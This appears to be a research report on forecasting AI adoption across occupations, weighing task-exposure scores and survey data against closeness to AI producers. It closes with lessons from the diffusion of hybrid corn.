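# Forecasting Which Occupations AI Will Reach Next: Social Network Diffusion and Task Exposure

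## When has AI reached an occupation, and who counts as close to AI producers?

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, that produces text, images, computer code or other content in response to a prompt. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, economists have tried to forecast which occupations the technology will affect. Most of them divide an occupation into tasks, judge whether AI could do each task or speed it up, and combine the answers into a task exposure score. Bookkeepers score high and roofers low, and the scores don't depend on whether people in those occupations actually use AI.

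People who study how new technologies spread have long worked with the idea that we often take up a tool after watching someone we know use it. A technology should therefore spread through ties between people, starting near its makers. AI would then first reach the occupations close to AI producers, who are the firms, engineers and researchers that build AI models and the software that runs on them. Task exposure and closeness to AI producers can lead to different forecasts, but comparing them requires some agreement on what it means for AI to "reach" an occupation and what counts as "close."

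### Order, speed, depth and effect

Adoption means actual use of AI for work, which researchers usually express as the share of workers or firms that use it. A forecast that AI will reach nurses next may be about the order in which occupations start to use it, or how fast the share of users then rises. It may also be about depth, which is how much of their work users do with AI, or about the effect on the number of jobs, their pay and the work they involve. A lawyer who checks one clause a month with a chatbot adds as much to adoption as a lawyer who drafts every contract with one, though their depth of use is very different.

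AI adoption can rise much faster in one occupation than across the workforce as a whole. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that adoption among all employed US adults rose from 35.1% in the second quarter of 2025 to 45.2% a year later. Among managers, it rose from 49.6% to 71.9% over the same period, more than twice as many percentage points.

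Fast adoption of AI does not necessarily reduce employment, so a forecast of who will use AI does not yet show who will lose work to it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, looked across industries in Europe and the US and found no clear evidence that AI use was associated with changes in employment. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, used a 2024 survey of workers in 35 European countries and detected no effect of adoption on the task changes workers reported. These results are early, and an effect may still appear.

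### The S-shaped curve

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population over time. If you plot the share of adopters against time, the line usually looks like a stretched S: it creeps up, then climbs steeply, then flattens as few people remain who want the thing and lack it. A common formula for it is the logistic curve,

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where A(t) is the share of adopters at time t, K is the ceiling, r sets the speed, and m is the midpoint, the moment when adoption has reached half of K. Suppose two occupations share a ceiling of 80% and a speed of 1 per year, but one has its midpoint two years later. When the leader stands at about 70%, the laggard stands at 40%. Three years after that the gap has shrunk from 30 points to about 3. So a difference in order can be large and still temporary, while a difference in the ceiling lasts.

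An S-shaped adoption curve can arise in different ways, so the shape alone is not enough to tell why people adopt. People may learn from one another, in which case growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from. Or people may not influence each other at all but gain different amounts from the tool. As it gets cheaper and better, it then becomes worthwhile for one person after another, with most adopting around the middle of the process.

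### How many workers use AI

The American figures above come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. The share answering yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. It was roughly flat until early 2025 and has since risen about two or three percentage points a quarter. This nearly linear growth is what one would expect in the middle of an S-curve, and it gives little indication of where adoption will level off.

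Other American surveys give different figures, mostly because they measure different things. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of employees in August 2026 used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers in March 2026 had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks, under a definition of AI that included machine learning and voice recognition. Of those users, 30% had not used it in the previous week, so about 38.5% of all workers had. This is close to the 39.2% who had used generative AI for work in the past week in the Real-Time Population Survey, a second-quarter figure reported in *Does generative AI save time at work?* on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog.

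Estimates of how many workers AI has reached depend on how surveys word the question. In the third quarter of 2025, Bick and colleagues found that 37.4% of American workers used generative AI. Gallup found that 45% used AI at least a few times a year, according to Axios' *The jobs where people are using AI the most*. Lin, writing for the Pew Research Center, reported that 21% did at least some of their work with AI. A forecaster could therefore call one-fifth or nearly one-half of the American workforce "reached" in the same quarter, with respectable data either way. The figure also depends on whether surveys count firms or workers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, put adoption at the end of 2025 at about 18% of firms and 41% of workers. Surveys also differ on the trend. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related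 technologies?* lists one American series, by Hartley and colleagues, in which work use has fallen.

The most recent figures for Europe come from the European Central Bank (ECB), which surveys about 20,000 people a month in 11 euro area countries. The share of workers who use AI on the job rose from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026 (Cyprus Mail, *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study*, 2026). In another ECB analysis, dated 27 November 2026, 44% of employed respondents used AI at least weekly and 18% daily (Business Quarter, *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%*, 2026).

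The US appears to be ahead of Europe, although the comparison above, taken at face value, puts the euro area level with the US or slightly ahead. In January and February 2026, Bick and colleagues asked workers in the US and six European countries the same yes-or-no question about generative AI, and 43% of Americans said yes, against 32% of Europeans, with a range from 36% in the UK to 26% in Italy. The ECB series is good for the trend within the euro area, but this survey deserves more weight for the gap between the continents because it used one question and one method. Part of that gap may have closed since the winter.

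Some European figures are much lower. Yanatma (2026) cites data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, that put AI use at work in the EU at 15% in 2025, but this is a share of everyone aged 16 to 74, including pensioners and students. Henseke's figure of 12% is a share of workers, but his survey dates from 2024.

### What "next" means once most occupations have started

AI has already reached almost all occupations to some extent. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) matched American workers to detailed occupations and found adoption above 20% in four out of five of them, but above 70% in only one in six. They call this "widespread but shallow". Google's records similarly showed Gemini use across many occupations by April 2026, but TechInformed reported that people used it for more than three-quarters of tasks in only 3% of occupations.

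Whether AI has reached an occupation therefore depends on the threshold chosen. If 20% of workers using AI is enough, AI has already reached nearly every occupation, and a forecast has little left to predict. If the threshold is 70%, or if only daily use counts, most of the order in which AI will reach occupations is still undetermined.

AI use seems to be deepening fairly fast, judging by Gallup's figures. Between the third quarter of 2025 and August 2026, the share of employees who use AI at all rose from 45% to 53%, while the share who use it daily rose from 10% to 16%. The deepening looks more modest when measured in hours. According to the FRED Blog, AI assisted 4.1% of all American work hours in 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If we divide these figures by the share of people who used AI in the past week, and assume that users work average hours, the average user had help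 for about 14.5% of the working week in 2024 and 16% in the second quarter of 2026. Most of the growth in assisted hours therefore came from new users. Since new users probably use AI lightly and pull the average down, established users may have deepened their use by more than this.

AI agents are a further stage of adoption. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work. Someone gives it a goal, and it plans the steps, operates other software and returns a result for checking. A paralegal might paste a contract into a chatbot and ask for a summary, but could give an agent a folder of 200 contracts and ask for a table of every termination clause. Using the agent this way requires access to the firm's files, permission from whoever controls them, and enough skill to notice when the table is wrong. An occupation can be near the top of the adoption curve for chatbots and at the very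 bottom of the curve for agents. The usual survey question will miss the move from chatbots to agents, because the paralegal would answer yes both before and after it.

### Producer proximity and how to measure it

Producer proximity is the closeness of an occupation, firm or place to AI producers, through colleagues, co-authors, job moves, friendships or shared skills. Some measures of it record real contact, while others record only similarity. Contact can lead a person to take up AI because an acquaintance did, which economists call a peer effect. Similar groups can also adopt AI together without either influencing the other. Because connected people tend to be alike to begin with, which sociologists call homophily, even a record of real contact doesn't prove influence.

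- Co-authorship: researchers count the papers that two people have signed together. This is real contact, often months of it, although a paper with hundreds of authors may join people who have never spoken. It is no use for occupations that do not publish.
- Reporting lines and code review: a company's organisation chart shows who manages whom, and its software records show which engineer checked whose code. Both capture real contact. Managers assign many of these ties, so they depend less on personal taste than friendships do.
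- Job moves between firms: employment records or online CVs show how many people have gone from, say, an AI laboratory to a bank. The contact is real, at least with the person who moved, who brings the know-how along. Flows between occupations are harder to read, since people mostly move to jobs for which they already have the skills.
- Web links between firms: a program collects the links on company websites and maps which firms connect to AI producers. A link often marks a real relationship, with a supplier or a partner for instance, but between organisations. It is weak evidence that any two employees have talked.
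- Online friendships between places: Meta divides the number of Facebook friendships between two places by the number of possible pairs of users and publishes the result as the Social Connectedness Index. The friendships are real ties. But a county with many friends in San Francisco may owe them to its students, and its accountants may know nobody there.
- Skill similarity between occupations: researchers take the skill ratings in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and calculate how nearly the profiles of two occupations match. This is likeness and nothing else. A statistician at a fisheries ministry may have almost the same profile as a data scientist at an AI company and never meet one.

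Skill similarity and job moves counted by occupation are the only measures of closeness that describe occupations directly. The others describe people, firms or places, so a forecaster has to convert them, for example by calculating what share of an occupation's members work on the same teams as software developers. This conversion can lose a lot of information. A minority of nurses work at hospital software companies, and an average for all nurses hides the ones who would show whether closeness makes a difference.

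### One pair of occupations, two predictions

Technical writers and paralegals both read long documents, summarise them and draft new ones to a fixed format, so an exposure score might rate both occupations at, say, 60%. But many technical writers work for software companies, where they attend meetings with developers and often ask them questions, while most paralegals work in law offices and may not know any developers.

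A forecaster who relies on task exposure alone expects technical writers and paralegals to follow the same adoption curve. One who relies on producer proximity expects technical writers to start adopting AI earlier or to adopt it faster. The difference should appear in the exposure residual, which is an occupation's actual adoption minus the adoption its exposure predicts. If occupations with an exposure score of 60% average 50% adoption, and technical writers stand at 65% and paralegals at 40%, the residuals are plus 15 and minus 10 points. Producer proximity predicts this pattern, which task exposure alone can't explain.

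The gap could have other causes. Technical writers are comfortable with software and might have adopted AI sooner even without any contact with developers. Paralegals handle confidential files, which may slow their adoption. AI producers may also build first for the kinds of work they see around them, in which case closeness matters through the product rather than through conversation. A fairer test would compare technical writers at software companies with those at a farm machinery maker, who do much the same tasks among different colleagues. If closeness only brings a head start, the two groups should reach about the same level of AI use after a few years. Proximity would then help forecast when AI reaches an occupation but not how much workers there eventually use it.

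## How well do task-exposure scores predict which occupations use AI?

The comparison of technical writers with paralegals assumed that 60% was the correct exposure score for both. If the score is wrong, the residuals are wrong too, and an apparent effect of closeness to AI producers may only reflect badly rated tasks. It therefore matters how researchers make these scores and how closely the scores match the AI use that workers report.

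### From a list of tasks to a score

Most exposure scores are based on tasks from O\*NET, which lists about 19,000 tasks across nearly 900 occupations. People or language models rate the tasks, and researchers usually give more weight to the more important ones.

The original method for scoring tasks' exposure to generative AI comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, first released in 2023. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 model both judged whether a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, could make each task at least twice as fast. A task gets 1 if an LLM alone could do this, 0.5 if it would take extra software built on an LLM, and 0 otherwise. The β score is the average of these ratings. Two variants change the 0.5 rating. Tasks that need extra software count as 0 in α and as 1 in ζ, which assumes that all of that software already exists.

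Here is a tax preparer with five tasks and made-up weights and ratings.

| Task | Weight | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare tax returns | 5 | 0.5 |
| Answer clients' written questions | 4 | 1 |
| Look up tax rules | 4 | 1 |
| Interview clients in person | 4 | 0 |
| Collect signatures and payments | 3 | 0 |

The β score is (5 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 + 4 × 1) / 20, or 52.5%. The α score is 8/20, or 40%, and the ζ score is 13/20, or 65%. The three scores differ only because of one assumption about software for preparing returns.

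Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) started from abilities instead of tasks, linking the abilities an occupation requires to what AI systems had shown they could do. Work that depends on reading comprehension therefore scores high, and work that depends on stamina scores low. Both sets of scores are now outdated as descriptions of what AI can do, since Felten's predate ChatGPT and Eloundou's describe LLMs as they stood in early 2023. Bick and colleagues note that Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) applied Eloundou's method with more recent models and got notably different scores.

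A more recent method takes tasks apart before rating them. "Prepare tax returns" includes gathering documents, calculating taxable income, entering data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising submission, and AI may be good at some of these and useless for others. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, therefore had a language model split the O\*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks and estimate how much of the task's time each one takes. Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then rated every subtask. The exposure of a task is

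E = [A + B + (100 − C)] / 3,

where A is the percentage of time AI could save, B is the percentage of the task AI could complete without a person, and C is the percentage on which people keep an advantage, for instance because it requires physical presence, trust or legal authority. Suppose that for tax returns A is 53, B is 40 and C is 40. The score is then (53 + 40 + 60) / 3 = 51. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the share of its workers who do each one.

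For A and B, Dominski and colleagues collected two answers from the language models, one based on capability alone and one allowing for economic, regulatory and organisational constraints, and kept the more conservative answer. So their score already includes a guess about barriers to use.

Most task-exposure scores rate whether AI could do a task, not which occupations will use it next. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) object that such scores ignore the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely adoption is and how soon it comes. Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about their own skills-based score in *The Iceberg Index*, comparing it to a map of earthquake zones, which marks where the risk is without predicting when anything will happen.

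### How much of adoption the scores explain

Bick and colleagues ran the most direct test of the scores, using the Real-Time Population Survey. They couldn't ask each worker about thousands of tasks, so they had workers type in a job title, matched it to an O\*NET occupation and showed them the ten most important activities in that occupation. Workers ticked the ones they do, 4.7 on average, and AI users then ticked the ones for which they regularly use generative AI. The four waves, run between August 2025 and May 2026, included about 13,900 workers, and the researchers reported adoption for occupations with at least 20 respondents.

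Six of the ten occupations with the highest rates of generative AI use at work are in computing, led by computer and information research scientists at 87.3%. The other four are public relations specialists (80.4%), personal financial advisers and chief executives (both 79.7%), and market research analysts and marketing specialists (78.7%). Animal caretakers (5.3%) and receptionists (7.6%) have among the lowest rates.

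Bick and colleagues compared these rates with exposure scores by calculating R², the share of the differences between occupations that a straight-line fit explains. It was 50% for Eloundou's ζ, 40% for β and only 5% for α. The gap between α and ζ probably arose because chatbots had gained many of the features, such as reading files and searching the web, that raters in 2023 would have counted as extra software. R² was 53% for Felten's score, 23% for an older score that Webb built from the text of patents, and less than 1% for a 2018 measure of exposure to machine learning.

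Felten's score explains about half of the differences in AI use between occupations (an R² of about one-half), which is a respectable result for a forecast published before ChatGPT existed. Closeness to AI producers is one possible explanation for the other half. Bick and colleagues note that Lindenlaub and co-authors, who linked a 2024 survey of German workers to administrative records, also found that exposure predicts adoption only moderately well.

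Exposure scores are much worse at predicting which individuals use AI. A worker's exact occupation accounts for 17.6% of the differences in AI use between workers, and ζ accounts for 8.1%. Bick and colleagues also looked at whether a worker uses AI for a particular task. The task itself accounts for 11% of the differences. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13%, and adding the worker's identity raises it to 44%. So some people use AI for much of their work, while others with the same tasks hardly use it. The researchers suggest that skills, beliefs, willingness to experiment and the work environment may explain this, but their survey measures none of these. Colleagues are part of the work environment, so peer effects could account for some of this large unexplained variation.

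### Why changes in exposure can predict better than levels

Dominski and colleagues scored every occupation at four stages of AI: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before they answer) and agents. The average score rose from about 12 to 27, 36 and then 45 out of 100. They compared the scores with adoption in 141 occupations from the Real-Time Population Survey and found that the increase in an occupation's score predicted adoption better than the score itself. The score at the agent stage explains 32% of the differences in adoption, while the increase from the first stage to the agent stage explains 51%. The increase from chatbots to reasoning models alone explains 60%.

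The reason is that an occupation's score at the agent stage combines its score before generative AI with the points added at later stages. The starting score measures exposure to an older technology, which required specialists to set up and spread narrowly, and its correlation with the use of generative AI is −0.01. Including it therefore adds differences between occupations that are unrelated to who uses ChatGPT. If two occupations both score 60 at the agent stage but started at 25 and 5, generative AI has added 35 points to the first and 55 to the second. A forecaster who uses levels would treat them as equal, while one who uses changes would expect more adoption in the second.

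This advantage is smaller than it looks, because Eloundou's ζ, which is a level, explains 54% of the differences among the same 141 occupations. ζ may do well because its raters considered only LLMs, so there is no older technology to subtract. The 60% figure may also be too high, because it is the best of several variants tried on the same data. The language models that produced the ratings behind it date from after much of the adoption, so they may have absorbed reports about which occupations use AI.

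The larger gap for forecasting is that the test relates changes in exposure to the level of adoption in 2025 and 2026, so it doesn't show that an occupation whose exposure has just jumped will adopt AI faster over the following year. Still, the approach is practical because researchers can rate the tasks again whenever a new generation of AI arrives, without waiting for a survey. Dominski and colleagues built their scores mainly to study how exposure affects employment once AI has arrived.

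### What turns exposure into use

Henseke used interviews with the roughly 36,600 workers in his European survey to study what strengthens or weakens the link between exposure and adoption. Interviewers asked whether they used AI at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", giving ChatGPT and similar tools as examples. Henseke measured exposure by applying Eloundou's rating scheme to the tasks in an OECD survey of adult skills. AI use rose from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of the workforce to nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth.

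Adoption was 10.1 percentage points higher in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI. Some of that difference comes from who works in exposed occupations and where. It shrank to 6.6 points when Henseke compared workers with similar education, seniority and computer use, and to 4.9 points when he also held constant their industry, workplace size and type of employment.

He then compared employees within the same occupation to see which traits strengthen the link between exposure and adoption. Four did when he considered all the traits together. Each standard deviation of exposure added 3.1 points more to adoption for men than for women, and 2.7 points more for people with a tertiary education than for those without. It added 1.9 points more for people whose work was one standard deviation higher in abstract content, such as solving problems or making difficult decisions, and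 1.6 points more for people with one standard deviation more say in how their organisation works.

Considering each trait alone, Henseke also finds a steeper link between task exposure and AI use among workers who receive training, control the order and pace of their tasks, or work at a site with more than 100 people. These differences shrink when the comparison includes the other traits. Routine work makes no clear difference either way.

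AI use rises most steeply with task exposure in countries where most people work at a computer nearly all the time. Among countries with similar computer use, it also rises more steeply where training is widespread and where jobs involve more abstract work. GDP per worker makes practically no difference. In Romania, exposure hardly predicts adoption because even people in highly exposed occupations rarely used AI.

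Most of Henseke's interviews took place in the first half of 2024, and the traits that distinguished early users may matter less now that far more people use AI. The gap between men and women, for instance, was much smaller in a survey that Bick and other researchers ran in Europe and the US at the end of 2025. Henseke's interviewers also asked nothing about contact with software developers or AI firms, so the four traits can't be compared with producer proximity.

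### Observed exposure and the gap it reveals

Surveys are slow, but AI companies can see directly what people do with their products. In March 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published a score called observed exposure that combines Eloundou's ratings with records of Claude use. Anthropic counts a task as covered if an LLM could in theory speed it up and the task appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that Claude carries out automatically count in full, and tasks that people do together with Claude count half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

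The tax preparer's score can be recalculated this way if the weights in the table above are shares of working time. Suppose a firm's software uses Claude to fill in returns automatically (25% of the time, at full weight), tax preparers draft answers to clients with Claude's help (20%, at half weight), and hardly anyone consults Claude about tax rules. Observed exposure is then roughly 25 + 10 = 35%, compared with a β of 52.5%.

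The gap is often wider in real occupations. In computer and mathematical occupations, Anthropic estimated theoretical exposure at 94% of tasks and observed exposure at 33%. About 30% of workers were in occupations with no observed exposure, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives, while data entry keyers were at 67%. Anthropic's explanations for the gap include model limitations, legal constraints, the need for particular software and the time people need to check results. For example, Eloundou's raters judged that an LLM alone could speed up authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for this.

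Theoretical exposure scores work well for identifying tasks that people rarely use AI for. Only 3% of the Claude use that Anthropic examined was on tasks that Eloundou's raters had marked as impossible to speed up. It is harder to predict which of the many feasible tasks people will use AI for first.

### Why one company's chat logs can mislead

Claude's users are an unrepresentative sample of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of American employment but account for 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude and 52% on the enterprise version. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations. An occupation can therefore look highly exposed in Claude's logs because its members like Claude, or untouched because they prefer a competitor's chatbot.

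Yin and Ogut compared the first and fifth releases of Anthropic's usage data, 14 months apart, and found that 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. They think new products and customers explain this more naturally than changes in what AI can do. None of the scores they built from Anthropic's or Microsoft's logs had a rank correlation above 0.41 with the AI use that workers reported in the Real-Time Population Survey.

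One proposed correction divides an occupation's score by how over-represented the occupation is on the platform. After this correction, statistical assistants fall 340 places in the ranking and customer service representatives rise 145. But applying it to a plain count of conversations leaves only each occupation's share of employment, with no information from the logs about use.

Sorting the conversations into tasks also introduces errors. The software that does the sorting usually doesn't know the user's occupation, so it tends to assign chats to tasks with generic names. Bick and colleagues found that 15.1% of ChatGPT use in OpenAI's data falls under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations that together employ 2.4% of workers. If a lawyer polishes a brief with ChatGPT, that chat can count towards the exposure of editors.

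Computing occupations score high on observed exposure partly because so many of Anthropic's customers work in software, and these occupations are also the closest to AI producers. Observed exposure therefore probably already reflects some producer proximity. A researcher who adjusts for observed exposure before estimating the effect of proximity would remove part of that effect. Eloundou's or Felten's scores are a better baseline for that purpose because they are not based on data about actual AI use.

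### Which occupations use AI more or less than their score predicts

Bick and colleagues used a straight line to predict each occupation's AI adoption from its exposure score, Eloundou's ζ. They published the largest exposure residuals, those of the ten occupations furthest above the line and the ten furthest below it.

| Above the line | Adoption (%) | Residual (points) | Below the line | Adoption (%) | Residual (points) |
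|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction equipment operators | 60.7 | +41.2 | Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6 | −46.4 |
| Computer and office machine repairers | 75.7 | +39.7 | Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 16.8 | −44.2 |
| Industrial electrical and electronics repairers | 73.2 | +39.0 | Tellers | 18.1 | −33.6 |
| Special education teachers | 70.9 | +32.3 | Customer service representatives | 30.1 | −30.9 |
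| Computer and information research scientists | 87.3 | +32.2 | Data entry keyers | 26.7 | −29.4 |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 49.0 | +28.5 | Operations research analysts | 33.0 | −28.0 |
| Information security analysts | 85.4 | +28.1 | Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 34.4 | −26.6 |
| Chief executives | 79.7 | +27.3 | Logisticians | 30.7 | −26.2 |
| Network and computer systems administrators | 82.4 | +25.8 | Food preparation and serving supervisors | 26.2 | −26.2 |
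| Shuttle drivers and chauffeurs | 55.9 | +25.8 | Animal caretakers | 5.3 | −25.3 |

Three of the ten occupations above the line look close to AI producers: computing research scientists (some of whom build AI), information security analysts and network administrators. Computer repairers might also be close. But there is no obvious reason why construction equipment operators, laundry workers or chauffeurs would know more AI engineers than bank tellers do.

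Some of the odder entries may be statistical noise. An occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included, and at that size an adoption rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Picking the 20 most extreme results from roughly 140 occupations also favours those with unreliable figures. The residuals for large clerical occupations, such as customer service representatives, are probably more reliable.

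The list omits two computing occupations that lie far above the line, but also several outside computing that make the computing group look less unusual. Four very different occupations below the line, from medical secretaries to operations research analysts, have the same expected adoption of 61.0%. That must be the line's maximum, reached when every task in an occupation counts as exposed. Any occupation with adoption above 61% therefore lies above the line whatever its score, by at least the difference. Computer programmers, at 81.2%, are at least about 20 points above the line, and software developers, at 78.8%, at least about 18. Public relations specialists and personal financial advisers are each at least about 19 points above it, and market research analysts at least about 18. People in these last three occupations work with words, money and customers, and most of them presumably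 have few dealings with AI producers.

Some computing-related occupations don't fit this pattern. Operations research analysts build mathematical models and often write code, but their adoption is 28 points lower than expected. Dominski and colleagues list adoption among web developers at 43%, just under the 45% average for the occupations in their comparison. Web developers work in the same industry as software developers, often in the same firms. The sample of web developers may also be small, but if contact with software developers were enough to make an occupation adopt AI, web developers should be well above average.

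Bick and colleagues explain the residuals differently. In their model, a worker uses AI for a task if the productivity gain exceeds the cost, which depends on both the task and the worker. Tellers and medical secretaries handle confidential records under strict rules, which raises the cost. They may also have weaker technical skills or less reason to try AI. Workers in occupations above the line tend to have more autonomy, so they can experiment without asking anyone. This is plausible, but the survey didn't measure autonomy. Henseke measured something similar, control over one's own tasks, and found that it added almost nothing once he accounted for abstract work and a say in the organisation's decisions.

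AI may be doing some of an occupation's work even when the occupation has a low residual. Customer service representatives and data entry keyers have some of the lowest residuals in the survey, but they came second and third in Anthropic's ranking of observed exposure. Anthropic increasingly sees customer service tasks in traffic from other companies' software, which calls Claude without a person typing anything. In that case, AI does part of the work while representatives can truthfully answer that they don't use it. Forecasts of adoption by workers will miss this kind of use, which has little to do with how close workers are to AI producers.

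These tables can't show whether closeness to AI producers raises adoption. They don't measure whom workers know, which teams they sit in or how many of them work for software firms, and the occupations above the line are too mixed to reveal a clear pattern. In Bick and colleagues' model, closeness to producers would lower the worker's cost of adoption, since a nearby developer can show them what works, but skill, confidence or a lenient manager would lower it too. Comparing workers within one occupation, as in the comparison of technical writers at software companies and at a farm machinery maker, could separate these explanations, but a survey with as few as 20 respondents in some occupations is too small for that.

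## What decided who adopted earlier technologies first, usefulness or social ties?

Long before AI, researchers debated whether usefulness or social ties decided who adopted a technology first. In the 1940s, rural sociologists wanted to know why some Iowa farmers had switched to hybrid corn ten years before others. Hybrid corn, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines, yields roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn.

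### What Iowa farmers remembered

The first well-known study, published in 1943 by the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, looked at how Iowa farmers adopted hybrid corn seed. Gross's job was to interview 300 farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. Most farmers had first heard of the seed from salesmen, but it was mainly their neighbours who persuaded them to try it. The number of new adopters per year followed a bell-shaped curve, so the total followed an S-curve. Ryan and Gross noted in a later bulletin, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, that the seed went from the experimental stage to practically universal use in Iowa in a little over ten years.

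These interviews are decent evidence that social ties mattered, though the farmers were recalling decisions, some made many years earlier. They don't show that ties mattered instead of profit, because a neighbour's field was also the best available test of how the seed performed on local soil. A farmer who followed a neighbour may have been persuaded by the yield. Both communities were in the same part of central Iowa, so comparing their farmers reveals little about why whole regions differed.

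Farmers also heard about hybrid corn from people with a stake in it. Henry A. Wallace, who founded the first company devoted to hybrid seed, promoted the corn for years in his family's farm paper. William L. Brown believes this support sped up adoption in Iowa and neighbouring states.

### Seed companies chose where to start

In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) asked why whole regions differed in their adoption of hybrid seed. He fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids in 31 states and 132 smaller districts, describing each place's adoption by a start date, a speed (r in the logistic formula given earlier) and a ceiling. He set the start date at the point where hybrids reached 10% of their ceiling, which he took as a sign that farmers could buy good seed in commercial quantities.

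| State | Start date | Speed (r) | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling (% of corn acreage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100 |
| Kentucky | 1940 | 0.59 | 7.4 | 90 |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 8.0 | 78 |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80 |

Georgia's farmers started planting hybrid corn 12 years after Iowa's, but the delay doesn't show that they were more conservative. Good hybrids for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s, so Georgia's farmers had little to adopt before then. A hybrid bred for Iowa doesn't necessarily grow well in Georgia, where the growing season, insects and plant diseases are different. Griliches called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing" because breeders had to repeat the work for each region.

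Griliches argued that seed companies first served the regions they expected to be most profitable. Start dates were earlier where corn covered more of the farmland. Selling was also cheaper there. In the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the Midwest, salesmen who called on each farmer sold almost 90% of the seed. Southern farms were small and isolated, which made such visits too expensive, so companies sold through stores. Executives of the major seed companies told Griliches that market size was one of the main things they considered.

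Another possibility was that hybrid corn spread from each area to the next. Griliches tested this by recording the earliest start date among each area's neighbours. Across states, that date had a correlation of 0.82 with the area's own start date, compared with −0.44 for the density of corn growing. He couldn't separate the two explanations at first, because corn growing thins out fairly steadily with distance from the centre of the Corn Belt.

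Griliches then grouped districts by the year in which they started and found that market density strongly predicted that year, even with the neighbours' dates held constant. This result is weaker than it looks because grouping places by the outcome to be explained averages away the ones that don't fit. When he grouped them by growing region instead, the estimate for market density still had the expected sign but was less than twice its standard error.

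The history of where hybrid seed companies started is more convincing evidence for usefulness. Scientists in New York and Connecticut did the original work, and a little hybrid seed was on sale in Connecticut in 1920, but large-scale production began in the Corn Belt, where the customers were. On a smaller scale, south-eastern Pennsylvania grew more corn than the districts around it and adopted hybrids before they did. If closeness to the inventors had decided the order, Connecticut should have led.

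Similar growing conditions also explain some of the geographic spread that looks like influence between neighbours. Hybrid corn spread faster from east to west than from north to south because the length of the growing season depends largely on latitude, so the same seed worked in distant places at the same latitude. Occupations with similar tasks may likewise adopt AI together because one product suits them all.

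### How fast farmers switched, and how far

Once hybrid corn seed was available, farmers switched to it faster where they gained more. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) attributes this partly to people noticing a large improvement sooner than a small one. Because hybrids raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, they added more bushels per acre where yields were already high. The amount of corn per farm and either yield or the measured gain from hybrids together explained 57% to 69% of the differences in speed, depending on the calculation.

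The same measures of profit also helped explain how much of each area's corn ended up hybrid. By 1959, nearly all corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid. In the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where yields were low and unreliable, use had levelled off at about 30 to 60% because the seed wasn't profitable on poorer land.

Most farmers first planted hybrid seed on a small part of their land and expanded later. Almost none planted their whole crop with it on the first attempt, and first-time users started with larger plots only near the end of the process. Acreage figures therefore mix the number of users with how much each one used. Surveys of AI use usually measure the two separately.

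Griliches accepted that personality, education and social environment could affect which individual farmers adopted first, but thought these factors averaged out over large areas. He had tried adding an index of living standards to explain why adoption was faster in some states than in others, and it made no clear difference. He also admitted that "poor corn area" and "poor people" were hard to tell apart in American data, since the two usually went together.

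### The sociologists reply

Rural sociologists questioned how much profit explained adoption. Brandner and Straus argued in 1959 that Kansas farmers took up hybrid sorghum more readily where they already knew hybrid corn, even though other areas stood to gain more from it. Two years later, Havens and Rogers argued that contact between farmers who had adopted hybrid corn and those who had not explained how quickly it spread better than profit did. Griliches replied that profit versus familiarity and profit versus contact were both false dichotomies. That seems right, since farmers have to learn about profits from someone, but it leaves open how much that learning slows adoption.

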